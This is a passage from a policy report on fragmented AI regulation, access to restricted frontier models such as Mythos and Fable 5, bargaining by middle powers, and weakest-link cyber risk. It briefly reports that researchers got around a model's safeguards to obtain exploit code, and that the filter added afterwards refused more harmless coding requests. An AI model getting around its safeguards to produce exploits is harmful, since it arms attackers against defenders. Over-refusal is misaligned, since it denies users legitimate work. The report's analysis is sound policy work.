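| By 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
| 14 January | X | Said that it had stopped Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal |
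| 16 January | The Philippines | Blocked Grok |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| Late January to 1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia | Restored access after assurances from the company |

None of the three countries that blocked Grok hosts a frontier developer, and they had no treaty or joint plan. They could still make a credible threat because the harm was severe and their citizens had plenty of other chatbots. They also got most of the benefits of a common rule without negotiating one, because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere and the company faced nearly the same demand from every government at once. It could meet that demand with a filter, which is cheap compared with retraining a model.

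It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved, because the company made its first change before any country had blocked Grok, and by the time it made the second it also faced a British investigation, hostile press coverage and pressure from American politicians. Ofcom could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The risk of that fine may well have worried the company more than a two-week block in Malaysia.

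The company's promise on 14 January is some of the best evidence for Christoph's side of the argument. Part of the new restriction applied only where the images were illegal, so countries without a suitable law received less protection. This fragmentation had visible consequences, but only for a safeguard outside the model.

Regulators have found lasting compliance harder to obtain than a quick concession. In June, IBTimes UK (2026) reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that an investigation had still found such images on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. The Omnibus introduced an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. The ban does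 at least apply to the tools as well as to the images people make with them. But if regulators struggle to enforce the law against child abuse images, where hardly anyone disputes the aim, they will find it much harder to enforce a contested duty to evaluate models.

### The search for a race to the bottom

Governments compete for AI investment, and the previous sections described several that put investment ahead of regulation. As with the rich state that dropped its planned AI law, such competition is a coordination failure only if the governments involved would all rather have kept their safeguards.

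There is little direct evidence that governments weaken AI rules because they are competing for investment. Kenya's rejected AI bill is not an example. French and German lobbying against the EU's duties on foundation models comes closer, but Lancieri and colleagues treat the French company Mistral's influence on those rules as a case of partial capture. A government protecting a domestic company might want weaker rules whatever other countries did. Chatham House writes that investment has a stronger "gravitational pull" than comprehensive policy. That is a plausible reading of recent politics, but it also doesn't show whether governments are responding to competition or would prefer weaker rules anyway.

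Data protection offers a closer parallel. Under EU privacy law, the country where a company has its European headquarters leads enforcement against it, and for many American technology companies that country is Ireland. Ireland has a reason to be lenient, because its treasury benefits from their presence while most of the affected users live elsewhere. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after other European regulators overruled its proposal to impose no fine. The original proposal fits Lancieri and colleagues' claim that companies captured the regulator to prevent enforcement, although the fine shows that the claim is too strong. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the AI Office, so no member state can offer developers of these models a more lenient regulator.

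Governments compete openly for data centres, but there appears to be no documented case of a state weakening an AI safeguard to win one, and there is good reason to expect few. A data centre in Norway can serve customers in Brazil, and Brazil's rules on AI products apply wherever the servers are. Relaxing rules on how people sell or use AI therefore does little to attract a data centre. Cheap electricity, land, tax breaks and quick permits do much more. Competition over these can harm public budgets and the environment, but it does not weaken most AI safeguards. Rules on training, such as copyright limits on the data a company may copy, are more vulnerable to competition between states, because a company may be able to escape them by training its model elsewhere.

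The same reasoning applies to companies' threats to leave. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might quit the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming law, but it still operates there. A company that leaves a large market loses its customers there, so the threat is costly to carry out. A threat to postpone a product is more believable. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

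In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that rules repel investors. He argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that racing to deregulate leaves every country less safe without giving any of them a lasting lead. One review he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, but this and much of his other evidence supports his case only indirectly because it doesn't concern AI. Large, rich markets attract investment and also tend to regulate, so investment and regulation would be correlated even if regulation discouraged some investors. For the same reason, the huge American share of AI investment doesn't show that light regulation attracts it.

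Abiri's point about clarity has some support in Europe. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that firms may rationally delay using AI because they can't predict their liability under overlapping EU laws. If unclear rules deter companies more than strict ones do, postponing a law while its standards remain unfinished could prolong the problem the delay was meant to solve.

### When different rules are useful

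A common rule can also be a bad one. Legislators wrote much of the current law between 2023 and 2026, for models considerably less capable than today's, and nobody knows which duties work best. If twenty countries adopt the same faulty definition, they all miss the same dangerous model. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the AI Act's influence abroad fits the Brussels effect less well than "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions pursue broadly similar aims by different means, compare results and revise their rules.

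The Korean and European thresholds could serve as such an experiment. If serious incidents involve models between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Korea's threshold is too high. If such models cause no trouble, the EU is burdening developers for little benefit. But this only works if Korea and the EU keep comparable incident records. Without them, having different rules still imposes costs, but regulators learn little from it.

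Differences also matter less when rules are cheap to follow. If compliance in the worked example cost 1 instead of 8, the company would gain more by complying in a single state (4) than by evading (3), so ten different rules could coexist. Countries can therefore set different rules on labels, complaints procedures or when a doctor must review an AI's advice. They have more reason to agree on expensive duties, such as testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

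### Recognition and a common minimum

Mutual recognition spreads the cost of compliance across countries without requiring identical laws. If ten states each accept a product that any one of the others has approved, the company pays 8 once and gains 42, just as it would under a shared rule. But the company can also choose where to seek approval. If one state's rules cost only 1 to meet, the company goes there and gains 49, and the other nine must admit a product that meets the weakest standard. Mutual recognition on its own would therefore solve fragmentation but make it much more rewarding for states to undercut each other's rules.

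A common minimum closes that gap. Each member agrees to require certain tests before approving a model, and the others recognise only approvals that meet the minimum. Members can add their own requirements, but each addition that needs a separate version of the product brings back some of the fragmentation. Refusing to recognise approvals from outside the group also gives non-members a reason to join.

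Full recognition for AI would be difficult to negotiate soon. Most of the rules are advisory, which leaves little to recognise, and many don't define the models they cover. Christoph proposes a smaller step, a "minimum contents" standard for evaluation reports. Every report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what hazards they looked for and what limitations they know of. An Australian regulator could then decide whether a European test met Australia's requirements, without accepting Europe's verdict or repeating the work. Evaluators could still use different methods, which is valuable because one method may find a risk that another misses.

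Shared reports might not save enough to change a company's behaviour. Suppose complying in one state costs a company 8 million, of which 7 million pays for testing and documents that all ten states can reuse and 1 million covers that state's own demands. Complying in all ten states then costs 17 million and leaves a gain of 33 million, slightly more than the 30 million from evasion. If only 6 million is reusable and each state's own demands cost 2 million, compliance costs 26 million, the gain falls to 24 million and the company evades. Shared reports are most promising for frontier models, because testing them is expensive and much of it doesn't depend on the country.

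States too small to influence a developer can also work through a larger regulator. Iradukunda suggests that they record serious incidents under the harm categories in the EU's code and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers, restrict a model's availability in Europe or order its withdrawal. This would make the smaller states dependent on the Office, since the better-resourced partner will tend to set the agenda. The Office is also short of staff and money for its own work, and it has no duty to act on a Kenyan complaint if Europeans aren't affected.

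Christoph warns that while official guidance remains vague, companies build compliance systems around their own reading of each country's rules, and these systems become expensive to merge later. Governments therefore have reason to agree early on the form of reports, even if they leave the substance of their rules open for years. They also need to watch who writes the common minimum, because Lancieri and colleagues consider the greatest danger to be harmonisation on terms that companies have pushed for. A weak minimum that also forbids member countries to require more would give companies the single worldwide rule they want and leave some countries with less protection than they have now.

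## Negotiating separately for access to frontier models

In 2026, governments outside the United States asked for models that an American company, and then the American government, would not supply. Governments that write rules for foreign developers usually assume that those developers want to sell in their countries.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered a general release too dangerous. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. According to Chatham House, the first recipients were twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than forty organisations that Anthropic did not name. Britain's AI Security Institute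 also received the model for testing. *AI and cyber risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely.

British and Japanese banks spent the spring of 2026 waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive promising British financial institutions access within days. In May they still had none. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that there seemed to be a political hold-up (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)). Sakamaki's *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos* (2026) reported that three large Japanese banks expected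 access by the end of May. Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reported that banks in both countries were still waiting on 2 June, and that OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 instead.

The programme widened that week. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, was to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries but did not name the countries. Each partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but credits the list to Anthropic's post, which doesn't contain it.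 9to5Mac cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among the new partners. Most countries still had no organisation in the programme.

### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes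 the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the cause to a discovery by Amazon researchers. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, and that the government would essentially halt new releases if it applied this standard to every developer.

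On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic negotiated the terms with the US government alone. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for their tests. It announced no similar promises to other governments.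 It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Users outside the United States therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms their governments had no part in setting.

The restrictions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*) and later dropped that restriction too.

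### What outsiders lost

The immediate loss was smaller than the reaction suggests. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been available for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. These should have included Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Organisations waiting for Mythos 5 to help defend their systems probably had more to lose from the delay.

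Governments reacted mainly to the risk of future restrictions. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the American decision "strictly nationalist". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance and said countries would be at fault only if they failed to diversify afterwards (Al Jazeera, *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances*, 2026, for both remarks). The European Commission said such controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, saw the decision as a step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal (*Dependence Day*, 2026).

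Several politicians publicly called for countries to work together, while governments privately asked for exemptions for themselves. Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, and a source told the press that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Ten days after the order, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the EU was seeking its own exemption. At their mid-June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details.

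### Bargaining by fall-back option

The terms a buyer can get depend on its fallback option, which is what it has if the negotiation fails. Suppose a year's access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a state, and the best alternative is worth 60. A deal creates a gain of 40. If supplying the state costs the developer nothing and the two sides split the gain equally, the state pays 20 and is left with 80.

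A government might offer a developer something other than money in exchange for model access, such as cheap electricity for data centres or the use of public data. It might also drop a safety rule that the developer dislikes, in which case bad bargaining terms lead directly to weaker governance.

Suppose ten such states want access but there are only five places. If they bid separately, a state without a place will outbid any price below 40, because it would still gain by paying more. The price therefore rises towards 40, leaving the winners barely better off than the losers.

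If the ten states negotiate together, the five places create a total gain of 200. An equal split gives the developer 100, or 20 per place, and leaves the states 100 to share. If each of the five states with a place then pays 10 to a different state without one, all ten end up with 70.

In this model, states do not get a lower price just by negotiating together. When there are enough places for everyone, ten states that negotiate separately pay 20 each. If they negotiate together, they and the developer split a gain of 400 equally, and each state still pays 20. Negotiating together helps only if access is scarce or the developer would lose more than the sales if talks failed. Suppose a joint walk-out would frighten investors and cost the developer 100 on top of the lost sales. A deal with all ten is then worth 500, and an equal split lowers the price to 15 each.

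| Situation | Price per place | What the average state is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Ten places, separate talks | 20 | 80 |
| Ten places, joint talks | 20 | 80 |
| Five places, separate bids | nearly 40 | just over 60 |
| Five places, joint talks | 20 | 70 |
| Ten places, joint talks, walk-out costs the seller an extra 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Ten places, separate talks, fall-back worth 80 | 10 | 90 |

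A state that negotiates alone can still halve the price it pays by raising the value of its fall-back from 60 to 80, as the last row shows.

A joint deal over scarce places is also hard to sustain. If one member privately offered the developer 25 for a place, it would be left with 75 instead of 70, and the developer would earn 25 from that place instead of 20, so both have a reason to make a separate deal. This is free-riding, and the bloc would need a way to punish members that do it.

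### Whether access was scarce

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to the best models will stay scarce, partly for security reasons. Developers hold back dangerous abilities and worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. If rivals can copy a model within six months, its developer has only that long to earn back what it spent.

Another reason is computing power. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, which is why a large consumer market used to give buyers influence. But each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that the developer could have used for someone else. Leicht therefore expects buyers' size to give them much less influence than it did with Microsoft's products. Falling costs don't solve this for buyers who need the newest model, because more capable models will exist by the time Mythos-level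 ability is cheap.

His argument is strongest for models with unusual hacking skills. For ordinary use, Fable 5 was on general sale two months after the first Mythos announcement and again from July. Glasswing had a limited number of places, so the auction in the example was possible, but no public evidence shows that countries bid against one another for them. Anthropic chose partners by how many people a successful attack on their software could harm. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

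The June order resembles an auction even less. Anthropic wanted to supply foreign customers and the US government forbade it, so paying the company more would not have helped. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than country by country. Britain's separate lobbying gained it nothing but doesn't seem to have worsened anyone else's terms, so the June episode is hard to call a coordination failure. The risk would be greater under a trusted-partner scheme in which Washington let allies compete for a few places. Giving every ally the same published conditions would remove much of the reason to compete.

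The United States did have something to lose, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). The order also undercut a programme that President Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American AI (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that acting alone could increase American influence in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

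Some news outlets suggested that Washington relented partly because it feared foreign rivals would gain customers. If so, buyers abroad had some influence simply because they could buy elsewhere. But this is outside analysis, and Anthropic's new filter and promises explain the timing at least as well.

Leicht proposes that allies give the seller something to lose. A government could offer an American company cheap energy for a data centre in exchange for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the company broke its promise, it would lose the power supply for an expensive data centre. If the US government forced the company to break its promise, it would anger American companies. One country can negotiate such a deal without waiting for others, but if many compete to host the same data centres, they may have to offer so much that they lose much of what they hoped to gain.

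### Groupings led by the great powers

While allies were asking for access, Washington and Beijing were both recruiting members for wider arrangements. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India, which joined in February. The EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France, within weeks of the order that cut off European users from two American models.

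A broader group of 35 signed the US AI Opportunity Statement in June. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and also signed Pax Silica.

Membership of Pax Silica has not guaranteed access to models. The June order applied to Japanese, Korean, British, Israeli and Indian users just as it did to everyone else outside the United States. The initiative may still be worth joining for its help with chips and minerals, and Brookings thinks it can offer useful protection against Chinese pressure.

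It is unclear whether a state can belong to more than one grouping. On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. In the draft, the department said that signing Pax Silica was a commitment that ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it. The department declined to comment. The draft is evidence of what some officials were considering, but it doesn't show that signatories have any such obligation.

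The draft was obviously aimed at the new Chinese organisation, but it did not mention China. Brookings points out that the wording was broad enough to cover a project among, for example, Japan, Germany and South Korea without Chinese involvement. States planning a joint project might hesitate even if they never receive the letter, because each would be unsure whether its partners would stay if Washington objected.

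The bargaining example shows how exclusivity could leave a state worse off. Suppose the state's fall-back of 60 is a Chinese model, and joining an American group requires it to replace that model with an alternative worth 30. The gain from American access rises to 70 and the price to 35, so the state is left with 65 instead of 80. If the United States then cuts it off, it has only 30. The draft letter concerned membership of organisations, so a ban on using Chinese models would go further. But a government asked to accept exclusive membership has good reason to find out beforehand whether such a ban could follow, and to ask for guaranteed access in return.

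### Aligning with one supplier

A Chatham House paper describes four options for middle powers. A state can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, align with the United States or China, share resources with other states, or hedge by combining several suppliers with some capacity of its own. Specialising gives a state leverage over those who need its component, and sharing resources might allow states to build a model together. Both take years, so a government that needs a model now can only align or hedge.

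The case for aligning with one superpower is strong. No middle power is likely to train the next Mythos, so the best models will come from one of two countries. An aligned state gets them without paying to develop them or to make several suppliers' systems work together. It can also offer a long commitment, which is worth more to a supplier than a customer who may leave next year. Chatham House thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats, little technical capacity or an already close relationship with one superpower.

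The United Arab Emirates is its main example. The country became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project, and used its capital, energy and position to secure investment and access to advanced models. OpenAI also offered it nationwide access to a chatbot. Few states have that much money and energy to bargain with. For Malawi, alignment would probably mean accepting whatever terms the supplier offers everyone.

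The main drawback is that the state has little recourse if the supplier's priorities change. It may also have to adopt the superpower's standards and values, and lose access to the rival's technology and markets. Even a close alliance does not guarantee access. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model in June along with everyone else.

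Chatham House advises aligned states to put the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. An agreement with the developer alone would not have helped in June, because a company has to obey an export-control order even if it has promised its customers access. The US government would have to give the guarantee, and it would probably insist on an exception for national security, which was its ground for acting in June.

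Hedging limits that risk but takes more skill. Chatham House cites Japan, which relies on American chips and cloud companies while paying for Japanese-language models for its public services. A state that hedges has to keep different systems compatible, and it may still become locked in to one of them as it adopts that system's data formats and trains staff to use it. Hedging may also arouse suspicion in both Washington and Beijing.

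In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) draws on South Korea, Singapore and India to argue that technically able middle powers can benefit from postponing commitments while it remains unclear whose technology and rules will prevail, and from aligning with one side only on selected matters. An early commitment could tie them to the wrong technology, perhaps irreversibly. This is persuasive for states with good alternatives. A state with poor alternatives has to use worse tools for a year while it waits, and if places are scarce, there may be none left.

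Aligning and hedging also overlap, since Chatham House wants even aligned states to keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems and to leave if the terms worsen. It accepts in its conclusion that none of the four paths guarantees full sovereignty.

### Open-weight models as a fall-back

A second American supplier is the easiest fallback to arrange. It protects a customer against one company's refusal or outage, as OpenAI's offer to the waiting banks showed. It protects much less against the US government, which restricted OpenAI's new model in the same month as Anthropic's.

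Open-weight models are different because nobody can withdraw a copy that a state has already downloaded. How good a fall-back they are depends on the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". In the bargaining example, that premium is the difference of 40 between access and the fall-back.

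Estimates of the gap vary with the date and the skill measured. Tran cites an older range of five to twelve months. In spring 2026, Leicht put companies such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI in October, is six to seven months for cyber capability. That would put the best open model roughly level with the closed models of March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It fits Anthropic's prediction in June that many other companies would have models of that class within six to twelve months.

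During the June dispute, Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to several other models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted, and by its own account the task was routine defensive work that needed none of Mythos's special abilities. The result suggests that an open model could have handled much of what foreign users lost when Fable 5 went offline, but it gives little indication of whether one could replace Mythos 5.

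It is harder to know whether developers will keep releasing good open models. Near-frontier open weights come mainly from Chinese companies. These companies can stop publishing at any time, and Leicht suspects they may. He also reports that they owe part of their success to distillation. If American developers learn to prevent it, open models could fall further behind even if Chinese companies keep publishing them. Winter-Levy describes a future in which this happens while progress is fast, and expects that the United States would then restrict its best systems more aggressively.

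A downloaded model also loses value relative to the frontier. Suppose that over the next year access to the best model rises in value from 100 to 120 while no better open model appears. The fall-back is still worth 60, but the gain from access grows from 40 to 60, and the price rises from 20 to 30. The bargaining position of a state whose fall-back depends on Chinese releases may therefore weaken even though it keeps every model it has downloaded.

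Running a large model also requires hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings notes that this exposes the project to American jurisdiction. If a state rents its computing power from an American cloud company, the same kind of order that cut off the closed model could also cut off its open-weight fallback. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy reserves of advanced chips together and keep open models ready for use.

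Even so, a modest fall-back can be worth paying for. In the example, raising its value from 60 to 80 lowers the price of access from 20 to 10, which saves the state 10 a year while it keeps access. In a year when the state loses access, the improvement is worth 20. Paying up to 10 a year for it is therefore reasonable even if a cut-off never comes, provided that the developer lowers its price. If the developer charges everyone the same, the improvement serves only as insurance, and its value depends on how likely a cut-off is.

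A government can do most of the preparation without a foreign partner. It can keep a tested copy of a good open model, secure hardware that it controls, and write its software so that staff can change models quickly. Chatham House adds that a government should set money aside and agree terms with alternative suppliers before it needs them. The June order took effect immediately, so a ministry that waits for the next order before testing its alternative will already have lost its existing service.

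## How weak protection in one place exposes others

A bank that obtained one of the restricted models in 2026 could repair its own software, but it still exchanged payments with banks that had no such model. If an attacker can reach a well-protected organisation through a poorly protected one, the well-protected organisation's safety depends partly on defences it does not control.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

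Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules matter in practice. Everyone's safety depends on the smallest contribution in a weakest-link problem and on the largest in a best-shot problem.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, defence is a matter of total effort. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the city has a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, one good builder is enough.

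In Varian's model, when protection depends on total effort or on the best single effort, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Checking an AI model for weapons knowledge is close to this case, since one good British test can serve everybody. When protection depends on the weakest member, a member that does less also lowers its own protection, so it has less reason to free-ride. But no member gains by doing more than the one that does least. Each matches the others up to the level it would choose for itself, so the member with the lowest benefit relative to its costs sets the level for all.

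If a group's members are alike, protection is an assurance problem, because each is willing to match the others at the level that is best for the group. Assurance is not enough when one member is much poorer, because that member will stop at the level it can justify, even if it is certain that the others would do more.

Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because each new member might be the one with unusually high costs, while total-effort systems become more reliable.

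In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. But cooperation under the weakest-link rule is fragile. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), players contributed towards a target without knowing exactly how high it was. This uncertainty harmed cooperation more under the weakest-link rule, where the other players could not make up for one low contribution. Organisations defending against a new kind of attack also don't know how much protection will be enough.

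### Three connected organisations

Suppose three organisations share a network, and a breach of any one harms all three. Two of them each repel an attack with probability 0.9, and the third does so with probability 0.4. If attackers try each one independently, the probability that no breach occurs is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324.

This is a less strict version of the weakest-link problem, because better protection anywhere helps a little. In the strict version, a single attack of unknown strength hits all three members, and the strong ones withstand any attack that the weak one withstands. Whether all three withstand the attack therefore depends only on whether the weak one does.

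| | Independent attacks | One attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.324 | 0.4 |
| One strong member improves from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
| The weak member improves from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.486 | 0.6 |

The strong member in the second row has eliminated nine-tenths of its own failures, but this barely changes the result. The weak member in the third row still fails four times in ten, but its improvement helps five times as much as the strong member's when the attacks are independent.

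Suppose a breach costs each organisation $100 million and improving the weak member's protection costs $30 million. If attacks are independent, the improvement reduces each organisation's expected loss by $16.2 million, so none would pay for it alone. The two strong members together would save $32.4 million, so they could pay the full cost and still come out $2.4 million ahead. Spending the same $30 million on raising one strong member to 0.99 would save the three organisations less than $10 million in total.

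So the two stronger members may gain most by paying to protect the weak one. They still have to agree on who pays, since each would prefer the other to do it. Their gain also depends on how breaches spread through the network. If a breach of the weak member did not spread to the other two, they would have no selfish reason to help.

### How the 2017 attacks spread

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 shows how far damage can travel. The self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off, according to Chatham House. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

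Weeks later, attackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread into the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its loss at up to $300 million. Within a company, it could also reach computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

NotPetya is a better example of a weakest link than WannaCry, because a single office running a local supplier's software exposed a worldwide business. WannaCry is a mixed case. The English hospitals could have protected themselves by updating their own computers, whatever anyone else did. The switch that stopped the attack was a best-shot contribution, because one person's discovery protected people who had done nothing to protect themselves.

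### What AI changes for attackers

In *A Mythos moment?* (2026), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, estimate the computing cost of attempting a complete attack. An attempt would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. However, a cheap model may need many attempts or never succeed.

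When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) that AI can shorten the time before attackers widely exploit a flaw from weeks to hours. A bank that needs a week to test a fix before installing it is then exposed for most of that week. But installing a fix untested is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages that cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion, according to an estimate the board cites.

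Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They still think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

### Banks without the newest models

Financial authorities spent much of 2026 warning about unequal defences. The ESRB describes inequality between countries with and without access to the best models, between attackers and defenders, and between rich and poor institutions. Some costs of defence, such as software licences and specialist staff, are largely fixed. A security team that costs €2 million a year takes 0.2 percent of revenue at a bank that earns €1 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns €20 million.

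In May 2026, the IMF said in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* that emerging and developing economies might be disproportionately exposed if attackers look for regions with weaker defences. The IMF was most concerned about correlated failures, in which attackers exploit one flaw at many institutions that use the same software.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis, addressed the same danger in August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked firms to prepare for disruption that affects several of them at once. According to the FSB (2026) summary of his letter, authorities should also support safe release of models "on a global basis".

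The European Central Bank said in November that even banks with strong cyber security face risks from unequal access to advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the central bank's latest review found deficiencies in cyber security or information technology at 92 percent of lenders. Access to better models would help those banks find flaws, but they would still need to get the flaws fixed.

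A large company may also be the weak link. In December, Clancy (2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies (*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*). Even a bank with a good security team can't repair a supplier's product.

These statements concern exposure and don't show that attackers have caused larger losses at banks without the newest models. The ESRB describes criminals using AI against small banks and cryptocurrency firms, but only in a hypothetical scenario to which it assigns no probability. Even in that scenario, most banks suffer only minor losses and the cryptocurrency firms fare worst.

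### How much difference Mythos made

The value of access depends on how much better the restricted models are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it.

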